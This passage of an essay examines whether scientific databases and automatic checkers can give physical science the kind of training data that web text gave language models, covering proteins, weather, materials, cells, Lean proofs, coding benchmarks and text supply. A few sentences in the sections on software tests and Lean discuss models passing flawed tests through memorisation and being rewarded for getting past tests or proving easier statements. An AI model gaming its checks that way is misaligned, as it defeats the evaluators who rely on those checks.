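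AlphaFold's use of sequences may be closer to saturation. It reportedly needs about 30 relatives of a protein for good accuracy. *Clustering the protein universe of life using DIAMOND DeepClust* describes a much larger database built from 19 billion sequences. The researchers sampled 10,000 of its protein families with at least 30 members, and only 732 of these had fewer than 30 relatives in the databases AlphaFold already used. More sequences can help such families, but most of the sample already had enough.

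### Weather

Weather services have measured the atmosphere for generations because people want forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) merged decades of these measurements into one record, ERA5, by running a modern forecasting program over the past and continually correcting it with observations made at the time. ERA5 used about 87 billion observations for 1979 to 2018 alone.

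ERA5 is a complete, hourly description of the atmosphere, including places where nobody was measuring. *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis* (Hersbach, 2023) gives its spacing as roughly 31 kilometres on 137 levels, with data starting in January 1940 and updated daily. According to ECMWF's *Copernicus service releases powerful climate monitoring dataset*, ECMWF expected the part back to 1950 to take up about 10 petabytes, and anyone can use it for free. That is about 10,000 times the size of the Protein Data Bank. The European Union funded ERA5, while many countries paid for the satellites, balloons and weather stations behind it. No amount of money could replace those observations, because nobody can go back and measure past weather.

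Training on this weather record resembles training on text, because the record contains the correct answers. The model predicts the atmosphere at six in the evening from its state at noon, and the training program compares the prediction with the record for six. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (Yu, Huang et al., 2026) used a version of the record on a regular grid that needed no further preparation.

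The weather record is tiny when measured in data-years, the unit Goldberg uses for robots. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026) uses training data from 1979 to 2016, which is 38 data-years against Goldberg's 100,000. But each hourly snapshot covers the whole planet, with 71 quantities at about a million points. That makes roughly 74 million numbers per snapshot and 25 trillion in all, more than the 15 trillion tokens used to train a typical language model. Neighbouring points and hours are so alike that most of those numbers add little, so neither the count of years nor the count of numbers is a good measure of how much there is to learn.

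ERA5 has been enough to train several models that match or beat the best conventional forecasting systems, which solve the equations of the atmosphere directly. The trained models also run far faster. Subramanian and colleagues trained a model with 204 million parameters in about six hours on 32 processors. It outperformed ECMWF's conventional forecast and matched GraphCast, a leading AI forecaster.

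Weather models also follow scaling laws. Yu and colleagues fitted five of them with the kind of curve Kaplan and colleagues had used for text, and found exponents between 0.34 and 0.51. At 0.51, ten times the data cuts the loss by a factor of 10^0.51, or 3.2. These exponents are several times larger than the 0.095 for text, but they aren't directly comparable with it, because the loss is a squared error for weather models and is calculated from probabilities for language models. The curve also relates loss to the data a model has processed so far, not to the size of the archive. It describes how a model improves as it works through the archive, and can't show what a larger archive would add.

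Subramanian and colleagues trained models with increasing amounts of compute and used the trend to predict the error of two larger ones. The first, with 385 million parameters, went through the 38-year record about six times, and the second, with 1.24 billion, about 14 times. Both had higher error than predicted. The team thinks the models had begun to memorise the record. Measures that discourage memorising helped but did not restore the trend.

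Extending the training data back to 1940 would roughly double it, though observations from before the satellite era are much sparser. Doubling it again would take until about 2113, because new weather can only be recorded as it happens. Finer measurements could add detail sooner, and the team names resolution as another likely limit.

Forecasters also have an agreed test, WeatherBench. Subramanian and colleagues followed its rules, making forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020, a year the model hadn't trained on, and scoring them against ERA5 up to ten days ahead. A model that copied ERA5's errors therefore wouldn't be penalized for them. But the next day's weather provides an independent check, and weather services already measure it.

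### Materials

Materials scientists wanted the properties of far more compounds than laboratories had measured, so they calculated the rest. The usual method, density functional theory, simplifies the quantum equations for electrons enough for a computer to solve them. A researcher enters an arrangement of atoms and gets its energy, which she can use to estimate whether the compound will hold together or break down into others.

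Databases of such calculations are synthetic data from a kind of simulator, and their size depends on how much computer time governments and companies pay for. Meta's Open Materials 2024 contains more than 110 million calculations. Experimental results are much scarcer. *Aligning Heterogeneous DFT Datasets* (2026) could compare calculated energies with measured ones for 1,234 compounds.

The simplification introduces errors, and these don't cancel out. Suppose a calculation has a random error of typical size σ and a fixed error b that always goes in the same direction. A model that learns from n similar calculations can average out the random part, leaving a typical error of

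√(b² + σ²/n)

If b is 0.1 and σ is 0.2 electronvolts per atom, the error is about 0.22 with one calculation, 0.102 with a hundred, and 0.100 with ten thousand. More calculations of the same kind would barely reduce it further.

Real errors do behave partly like this. *Aligning Heterogeneous DFT Datasets* finds that energies from two common versions of the method, PBE and r²SCAN, differ by regular offsets that depend on the chemistry. *Matlantis-PFP v8* (2026) reports that a commercial model's predictions had about the same average error against measured energies as the r²SCAN calculations themselves. The model had apparently learned most of what it could from such calculations, and more of them would hardly bring it closer to experiment.

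Better calculations are harder to run. *A Foundational Potential Energy Surface Dataset for Materials* (2025) describes a public dataset calculated with both PBE and r²SCAN, the better method. The r²SCAN calculations took more computing, and only 77 percent of them succeeded, compared with 86 percent of the PBE calculations.

A remedy that takes less computation is to train a network on the difference between PBE and r²SCAN and use it to correct the larger stock of PBE results, as *Aligning Heterogeneous DFT Datasets* proposes. Robot training can similarly mix a few real demonstrations with many simulated ones. But r²SCAN is also an approximation, so the remaining error can be found only by measurement.

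The offsets also make the databases hard to combine. Two databases may store results in the same format yet list different energies for the same compound because their makers chose different versions of the method. A model trained on both without correction would learn from contradictory values.

### Cells

Cell biologists use single-cell RNA sequencing to count the RNA copies that each gene has produced in a cell, which shows which genes are active. Collections of these counts often cover hundreds of millions of cells, according to *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (Souza and Mehta, 2026). Public funders, charities and companies have paid for them, and falling sequencing costs make further growth likely.

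Since 2024, developers have also collected data specifically to train models that predict how cells respond to drugs or to having a gene switched off. Tahoe-100M, a dataset released by a biotechnology company in 2025, covers about 100 million cancer cells treated with drugs. The company's model, Tahoe-x1, has 3 billion parameters.

The usual test of such models is to predict how a disturbance changes the activity of every gene. One simple baseline adds up known effects. If switching off gene A raises the activity of gene X by 2 units and switching off gene B raises it by 1, this baseline predicts that switching off both will raise it by 3. Another baseline predicts the average effect seen in training, whatever the disturbance.

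In 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared five large cell models and two other neural networks with simple baselines on three sets of experiments. None of the models consistently beat the baselines, according to *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026), which lists several other tests with similar results. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (November 2026) still describes the evidence this way.

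Souza and Mehta found much the same when they tested models on recognising cell types and telling infected cells from healthy ones. Their method ranks a cell's genes by activity, then uses simple linear mathematics to compare the result with known cells. It matched or came close to the best models with a tiny fraction of the computing power, and it beat them on cell types and species missing from the training data. Souza and Mehta ran the large models themselves on the same data splits, but did not adapt them to each task. Doing so might have improved the large models' scores.

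Some newer models do better. *CellMSA* (2026) reports that its model predicts the effects of switching off genes more accurately than two recent rivals, and more accurately than the same prediction module given raw gene activity. But the test covered 100 genes in four cell lines, which is too small to overturn the earlier results.

*Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that no design performed best on every dataset and measure. On two datasets, two of the best models at identifying which genes respond used gene descriptions processed by language models. What biologists had already written about genes was evidently quite useful, even in a field with hundreds of millions of measured cells.

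The same study warns that a model can accurately reproduce a cell's overall gene activity and still be poor at predicting the effects of a disturbance. Most genes barely react when one of them is switched off, so a model can score well by predicting no change. Similarly, a video model can score well by predicting that the next second will look like the last.

### What the successful databases had in common

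| | Proteins | Weather | Materials | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest or best-known collection | 251,806 structures, plus billions of sequences | Hourly global record since 1940 | Over 110 million calculations | Hundreds of millions of cells |
| How comparable are the entries? | One archive checks them all | One program produced them all | Methods differ between databases | Readings vary between laboratories |
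| How much of the answer does the input determine? | Nearly all of the structure | Most of it, for a few days ahead | All of it, but the answer is approximate | Only part |
| Test | Unpublished structures, every two years | Held-out years, and tomorrow's weather | Measured energies, for few compounds | Several benchmarks that rank models differently |

Dataset size clearly doesn't explain which models succeed. AlphaFold 2 learned from the known structures of about 100,000 proteins, while cell models trained on far more examples often do little better than simple additive baselines.

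The third row probably matters most. A protein's sequence contains almost all the information that determines its structure, as Souza and Mehta point out, whereas a cell's RNA counts leave out signals from neighbouring cells and much of what happens after a gene becomes active. The counts are also noisy and miss many active genes. Because the measurement destroys the cell, nobody can record the same cell before and after a disturbance. A weather model, by contrast, can train on records of the same atmosphere at noon and in the evening. Yu and colleagues found that two of their five weather models worked well with a single layer, which suggests that the next six hours follow fairly simply from the present.

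Spinner and colleagues' study supports this explanation with evidence from one field. Protein sequences were excellent data for predicting structure but much weaker for predicting function, which can depend on where a protein is and what surrounds it.

Variety also matters, and the number of measurements can overstate it. If a laboratory measures 1,000 cells after switching off each of 100 genes in four cell lines, it has 400,000 cells but only 400 different experiments. More cells make each result less noisy but don't show the model a new kind of disturbance. The Protein Data Bank also has some repetition, because its quarter of a million entries include many versions of the same protein, but each new protein adds information about how chains fold.

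A trustworthy test adds no data, but it lets researchers see which methods work. The CASP competition provided such a test for decades before AlphaFold. In cell biology, researchers often can't check a model's account of how genes control one another, because nobody knows the true answer. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* therefore uses an artificial dataset to check such accounts.

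Four cases can't show which of these conditions is essential, because proteins and weather met nearly all of them. Robot recordings meet some of them. Like the weather record, they include the correct answer. But a camera image doesn't show how slippery a glass is, and two operators may pick it up in different ways, so the input doesn't fully determine the answer, as is also true for cells. Robotics also has no shared archive where every recording is checked, and developers mostly test their own models on tasks they chose.

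### Could anyone build another one?

Proteins and weather are good evidence against the strong claim that no physical field can have anything like the web. Both had a large, free and varied stock of data before AI developers needed it, and models trained on that data came to rival experiments or physics-based models. The amount of data required was also modest by the standards of the debate about robotics.

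But these databases took decades to build. The Protein Data Bank was almost 50 years old when AlphaFold 2 won its competition, and weather models depend on satellites that governments have launched since the 1970s. Much like web text, the data was a by-product of work people did for other reasons. Biologists solved structures to answer questions about particular proteins, and forecasters took measurements to make forecasts. This fits Lu's argument that the best training data comes from something people would do anyway.

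The cost alone wouldn't rule out building another Protein Data Bank. At $100,000 each, the 100,000 protein structures that AlphaFold learned from would cost $10 billion, less than investors put into humanoid robots in the first eleven months of 2026. Time and expertise are harder to buy. Someone with that much money in 1971 would still have lacked the X-ray sources, the detectors and most of the 60,000 trained scientists the work required.

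Purpose-built collections are therefore the better guide to what robotics can expect, and so far they support the pessimists more than the optimists. Calculated materials data can grow as fast as computing power allows, but the calculations introduce errors. The cell collections are large but haven't yet produced models that clearly beat simple methods. But they are only a few years old, and at that age the Protein Data Bank had too few structures to train a model.

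Other fields could copy the deposit rule sooner than any other part of the protein story. Robotics has no similar rule. Chinese state centres that collect robot data don't have to publish it, and companies often forbid their suppliers to resell it. A rule also works only when contributors get something in return. Structural biologists got publications, but Timmerman Report's *Harell Data Debuts With $15M To Change Incentives* (2026) remarks that they "never got a nickel" from AlphaFold's success. The start-up it describes has raised $15 million to change the incentives for sharing data, which would pay for 150 new structures at $100,000 each.

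## Cheap checking in mathematics and code, slow experiments in physical science

A database like the Protein Data Bank takes decades to build. In fields without one, researchers can sometimes generate training examples instead, if they have a quick way to check a model's answers.

Suppose a model writes 100 attempted proofs of a theorem and a proof-checking program accepts two. The developers now have two correct proofs that no person had to write. Reinforcement learning that rewards these proofs helps the model succeed more often, and the model can then move on to harder theorems.

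The cost of each correct example is

(a + v) / p

where a is the cost of an attempt, v is the cost of a check, and p is the share of attempts that succeed. If an attempt costs 10 cents, a check costs 2 cents and one attempt in 100 succeeds, each correct proof costs $12. If a check costs $6, the figure is $610. A model that succeeded half the time would bring that back down to about $12, so a better model can partly make up for an expensive check.

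Developers already rely heavily on training models against checkable rewards. A review of 2025 quoted by hsu.cy (2025) credits most of that year's progress to longer training of this kind. It calls the rewards "non-gameable", though software tests are easier to game than proofs.

A verifier doesn't replace data entirely. The models that benefit had already learned a great deal of mathematics and programming from text, and somebody has to supply the problems. A proof checker also adds no facts about the world. Like self-play at Go, it helps a model learn the consequences of fixed rules. Researchers can't derive the exact hardness of a new alloy from such rules, so they have to measure it, and each experiment adds a fact that nobody had before.

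### Verifier's law

In a July 2025 post, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily someone can check the answers. He predicted that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Proposing a new diet, such as eating only bison and broccoli, is quick, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

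Wei lists five conditions:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- A check takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The result follows the real quality of the solution closely, with little noise.
- Solutions can be ranked, and not only passed or failed.

One problem that meets all five is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. Google's AlphaEvolve system works on problems like this by proposing many solutions and building on the best. Developers can also make a task easier to check by preparing, for example, an answer key or a set of software tests in advance.

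Wei gives no measurements to support the word "proportional". His evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have solved most of them. But he also says that benchmarks that lack the first four properties struggle to become popular, so few well-known cases could prove him wrong. The law is better read as a rule of thumb, with the plausible explanation that a network learns most when it can take many training steps that each carry a clear signal. Wei thinks this is why AI has advanced so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

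### Checks in a day

MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran two proof checkers on a proof of 17.4 million lines. One took about 28 minutes and the other just over three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). At the slower speed, checking a proof of 1,000 lines would take about a tenth of a second. The computer first has to convert the code into a form these checkers can read, so the table below allows one minute.

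The other rows depend on assumptions too. The computer costs $1 an hour, and a software test suite runs for five minutes. A robot's attempt takes 200 seconds, the limit in Physical Intelligence's laundry experiments, plus 100 seconds to reset the scene. An hour of recording costs $71 to $143, the Chinese price. The cells grow for three days on a 384-well plate, at a guessed cost of $1 to $10 a well.

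| Check | Wait for a result | Results a day from one set-up | Cost per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | 1 minute | 1,440 | 2 cents |
| Software test suite | 5 minutes | 288 | 8 cents |
| Robot attempt | 5 minutes | 288 | $4–8 |
| Cell-growth experiment | 3 days | 128 | $1–10 |

On these assumptions, a robot produces results as fast as a test suite, but each result costs at least 50 times more. A software company can also rent 1,000 computers for an afternoon, while a robotics company that wants 1,000 attempts at once needs 1,000 robots, space to keep them, and people to put the laundry back after each attempt.

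One plate in the cell experiment gives hundreds of results, and a laboratory can fill more plates, but it has to wait three days before it can use them to choose the next experiment. That allows about 120 rounds a year, while a proof checker could complete that many in two hours.

Cells are also noisy. To tell two recipes apart reliably, a researcher needs roughly

n = 16 × σ² / d²

wells for each, where σ is how much identical wells vary and d is the difference she wants to detect. If identical wells vary by 20 percent and she is looking for a 10 percent improvement, she needs 64 wells per recipe. The plate then compares six recipes instead of 384, and each one costs $64 to $640. A proof checker gives the same verdict every time, so one check is enough.

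### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematical work can be checked more reliably than work in any other field, and AI progress in mathematics in 2026 beat nearly every forecast. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of problems with automatically checkable answers, the best score was about 5 percent when the set launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version in September 2026.

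Research mathematics mostly requires proofs, which are harder to check than final answers. OpenAI tried ten research-level problems in February and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Since then, AI companies have increasingly had their models translate proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code called the kernel does this checking. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

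In August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results that each solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem. The company estimated that finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at its usual prices, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In September, it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, which is one of the seven Millennium Problems, each with a $1 million prize. The work used 10,000 AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). It took 88 hours, and writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

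On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, that is probably more Lean than people have ever written, and forecasters had given a 10 percent chance of another Millennium Problem being solved by the end of the year.

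Volunteers certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains how. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the version of the hypothesis that experts had already examined in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Several independent checkers then accepted every step. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November because its rules require publication and at least two years for mathematicians to accept the result.

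If a model can write more Lean than people ever have, having few human examples is evidently not a barrier when a computer can check the output. But it's less clear that the proof checker taught the models to find these proofs. OpenAI's model found the arguments for the August results before writing them in Lean, so Lean confirmed the answers but didn't guide the search. The model may have learned to reason from other checkable rewards, from mathematical text, or from both.

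### What happens without the checker

OpenAI's 6 October release shows how much depends on checking. The company posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, the model succeeded on about one problem in 11. The average result used the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

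Only about 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Within a day of releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the other two (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). The company revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had been checked in Lean (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)).

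Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He worries about the manuscripts that have no Lean version, which are the majority. Volunteers could certify 17 million lines of Lean in a day, but specialists will probably need months to check a few hundred ordinary papers.

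### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in the code. A person still has to confirm that this statement matches the intended problem, and that the code doesn't assume what it was meant to prove. This also matters for training, because a model that writes its own statements could get rewarded for proving something easier.

The Lean code may also differ from the paper published with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean version and found that one step in the paper is a stronger claim than the matching step in the code. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), but the code can't confirm that the paper's proof is correct.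 OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs.

People can now accept a proof that they don't understand. OpenAI announced in October that a model had shown that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five physicists accepted the result by checking that about a million lines of Lean matched the problem, and said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). This bothers mathematicians, who want to know why a theorem is true, but a valid proof is a valid training example whether or not anyone has read it.

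### Tests that reject correct programs

Software tests also take little compute to run, but they are much less reliable checks. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, a model gets a description of a fault in a real program and has to change the code to fix it. The model can't see the tests, and it passes only if all of them succeed. In 2024, three software engineers reviewed each of the benchmark's 500 problems to remove bad ones.

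In February 2026 OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) why it had stopped using the benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 tries, with at least six engineers reviewing each. In 59.4 percent of them, or 82 problems, the tests or the description had serious faults:

- In 35.5 percent, the tests demanded details that the description didn't mention. One required a function with a particular name, so correct programs that used another name failed.
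- In 18.8 percent, the tests covered extra features. The description of one problem mentioned a single fault, while its tests checked the repair of three.
- The remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

Those 82 problems are 16.4 percent of the benchmark, so if no honest solution could pass them, the highest honest score would be 83.6 percent. The best models had reached 80.9 percent. But models could sometimes pass the faulty problems through memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible, and in one case its reasoning included the required detail from the program's release notes. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions.

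OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit in July. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken. In 9.4 percent of all tasks, the most common fault engineers found was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete repairs could pass.

Tests that accept wrong answers do the most harm in training, and the harm grows with the difficulty of the task. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and 5 percent of incorrect ones. If the model writes a correct program 10 percent of the time, 100 attempts produce on average 10 correct programs and 4.5 incorrect ones that pass, so 31 percent of the accepted programs are wrong. If the model is right only 1 percent of the time, 83 percent of the accepted programs are wrong, and training on them would mostly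 teach it to get past the tests.

The same calculation applies to judgements made by language models. Cunningham (2025) predicts in *LLM verification* that checking will spread from proofs and code to other knowledge work, with several models certifying that a document is accurate, consistent and original. Developers would then have a verifier for far more tasks, but it would make more errors than Lean and be least useful where correct answers are rare.

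### When the laboratory does the checking

Language models have also begun to choose laboratory experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a liquid containing the working parts of cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory mixed each batch of recipes, measured the output and returned the results to the model, which chose the next batch. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes, and the cost of the protein fell to 40 percent below the best earlier result. GPT-5 beat that earlier result after three rounds, which took about two months.

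That is about 6,000 recipes a round, so the laboratory got many results but few chances to learn from them. The task also suited Wei's conditions unusually well. The protein glows green, so a machine can measure the yield from its brightness, and everyone agrees that cheaper is better. The companies demonstrated the gain only on this protein, so other proteins may not benefit as much.

In December 2025, OpenAI reported earlier experiments with the company Red Queen Bio. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard method for joining pieces of DNA and getting bacteria to copy them, and scientists carried out the experiments. The final method produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard one from the same amount of DNA. Results came quickly here too, because bacteria grow overnight.

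A third case is Robin, a system of language models that the non-profit FutureHouse described in 2025. Robin proposed a glaucoma drug, ripasudil, as a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People tested the drug on eye cells in the laboratory, and the project took about two and a half months. But finding out whether the drug helps patients requires clinical trials, which take years.

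### Can calculation replace the experiment?

If computers could calculate the results of experiments, physical science could check answers as easily as Lean checks proofs. They nearly can for some questions, such as the shape of a protein or the approximate energy of a crystal. These calculations are most useful for deciding what to test. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 candidate materials are good, and a calculation keeps 90 percent of the good ones and 5 percent of the bad. The laboratory would test 585 candidates instead of 10,000 and miss ten good ones.

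Repeating the calculation won't recover those ten, because its errors are built in, as they are in the materials databases. The laboratory also has to make each candidate, and a calculated energy doesn't include a method for making it. For living cells, there is no dependable calculation.

A related limit is that a proof can establish what follows from a physical theory, but only measurements can show that the theory describes the world. Physicists already trusted Yang–Mills theory before it had a proof because its predictions match measurements extremely well. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the proof a "very important milestone" but doubted that it would change how physicists work.

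### Fewer experiments or faster ones

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an early version of the argument about speed in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that the speed of the outside world would limit even a very intelligent AI, since cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments must be done in sequence. He still expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, partly because better scientists choose better experiments and invent ways around slow ones.

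A simple calculation illustrates both halves of his argument. Suppose a year-long project consists of eight months of thinking, planning and writing and four months of waiting for experiments. If AI made the first part instant, the project would still take four months, so it would be only three times faster. To be ten times faster, it would have to finish in 1.2 months, which would also require cutting the waiting by 70 percent.

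Better models could speed up physical science by needing fewer rounds of experiments, which is the strongest reply to the claim that the physical world sets the limit. But GPT-5 got its protein result by running an enormous number of experiments, so that result isn't evidence that models need fewer. Even so, a tenfold gain seems possible where rounds are short and a laboratory can run thousands of tests in each.

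The reply is weakest where a single round of experiments takes years. No experiment can show in five weeks that a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, unless doctors can rely on an earlier sign, such as a change in the blood. Cholesterol is such a sign for some drugs, but researchers needed long trials in patients to learn when they could trust it.

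## Does running out of text end the advantage of language?

Developers can generate new examples in mathematics and code because the results are easy to check. But most of what a language model learns in pretraining comes from ordinary web text, and the supply of that is limited. Once developers have used it all, language might lose its advantage over robotics and laboratory science.

### How much text there is

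In 2024 Epoch AI put the text stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) explain the method in *Will we run out of data?*, which they revised that year:

1. Google's index, which stands in for the searchable web, has about 250 billion pages.
2. An average page contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Multiplying these out gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. The team's own median is 510 trillion, because it combined ranges of values and not single numbers.
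3. Only 10 to 40 percent of this text, after developers remove duplicates, is good enough to train on. That leaves 51 to 204 trillion tokens.
4. A model can learn more by going through the same text several times. The team treats this as equivalent to having three to five times as much text.

If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition triples its value, the stock is equivalent to 306 trillion tokens. It therefore probably contains about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text.

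People have written much more text than this on closed platforms such as Facebook and in private messages. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding this text could bring the raw total to 3,000 trillion tokens but would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Training on it would also violate users' privacy, and competing companies control different parts of it.

### When training sets would catch up

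Epoch AI finds that the training sets of language models have grown 3.7-fold a year, doubling about every six months. Villalobos and colleagues, using about 80 models from 2010 to 2024, found slower growth of 2.4-fold a year. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025, has one of the largest training sets with a published size, at 36 trillion tokens. The table shows when a set of that size would match the stock if it kept growing at either rate.

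| Text stock (tokens) | Growth of 3.7 times a year | Growth of 2.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | Early 2026 | Mid-2026 |
| 300 trillion | End of 2026 | Autumn 2027 |
| 1,000 trillion | Late 2027 | Early 2029 |

Computing power gives a second way to estimate the date. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, and the Chinchilla study found that a model makes best use of its compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. Together these give the data D that suits a training run of C operations:

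D = √(20 × C / 6)

The largest training run Epoch AI knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which corresponds to 41 trillion tokens. A run with 100 times the compute would need about 410 trillion. Compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, so a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, a run that size would come in the first half of 2028. Epoch AI's median date for running out of text is also 2028, with an 80 percent range of 2026 to 2032.

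Developers may reach the limit sooner if they "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on more text so that it costs less to run. Epoch AI calculated that they would reach it in 2027 if they overtrained by a factor of five, and in 2025 if they overtrained by a factor of 100.

Published training sets haven't followed either trend. The largest would have had about 160 trillion tokens by mid-2026 at the faster rate, and about 100 trillion at the slower rate. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a leading Chinese model, gives a corpus of just over 32 trillion tokens, slightly less than Qwen3's. Epoch AI's table lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, but only 23 trillion for the smaller model released the same day, so the larger number may be an error or a rough inference. The companies with the strongest closed models mostly keep their training set sizes secret.

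### Sutskever's fossil fuel

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared web text to fossil fuel. "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more," he said. Vedder borrows the comparison to explain what robotics lacks.

Web text resembles oil in some ways. It built up before anyone wanted it for AI training, and companies' demand for it has grown much faster than the supply. But training doesn't use text up, so a developer and its competitors can all train next year's models on the same pages.

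Researchers have also found more usable text on the same web. In November 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues forecast in *Will we run out of ML data?* that high-quality text would run out before 2026. They estimated the supply at about 10 trillion tokens, half of them from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. The finding that models benefit from training on the same text more than once raised it by a further factor of two to five.

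### What developers did next

Pretraining runs stopped growing so quickly, though a shortage of text was probably not the main reason. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the slowdown, which it calls "a pause, not a halt", to a lack of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve a model. A run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would have needed about 800,000 chips for months, but OpenAI had an estimated 500,000 in total.

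Reinforcement learning was the main cheaper method. Developers also paid for text. DeepSeek, for example, says it trains on data licensed from other companies as well as on public web pages.

Other models were the largest new source of pretraining text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a 20-trillion-token mix. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for the project, including about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of computer code. If all of these tokens went into the mix, they made up about two-fifths of it.

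Models kept improving through these changes. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, GPT-5.5 scored about 8 points higher than GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI later gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, 17 points above GPT-5. Most popular benchmarks test work that is easy to check, so the index may overstate progress on harder-to-check work.

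### Can models learn from generated text?

In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported that models get worse when each one trains on the output of the one before, an effect called model collapse. The models lose rare content first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 contains an unusual word, and a model that has learned this frequency writes 1,000 sentences. The chance that none of them contains the word is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent. If the word doesn't appear, a second model trained only on those sentences will never see it, and neither will any model after that. Over many rounds, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic.

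Keeping human text in every round prevents this, because the rare word is always in the training data. Villalobos and colleagues list this as a remedy, along with making the generated text more varied.

Filtering is another remedy. DeepSeek's developers removed mass-produced and template-based pages from their web data to reduce the risk of collapse. This precaution makes sense given how much text models produce. OpenAI's models reportedly wrote 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, which Villalobos and colleagues compare to the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl. Most of those words probably stayed in private conversations, but some must have reached the web.

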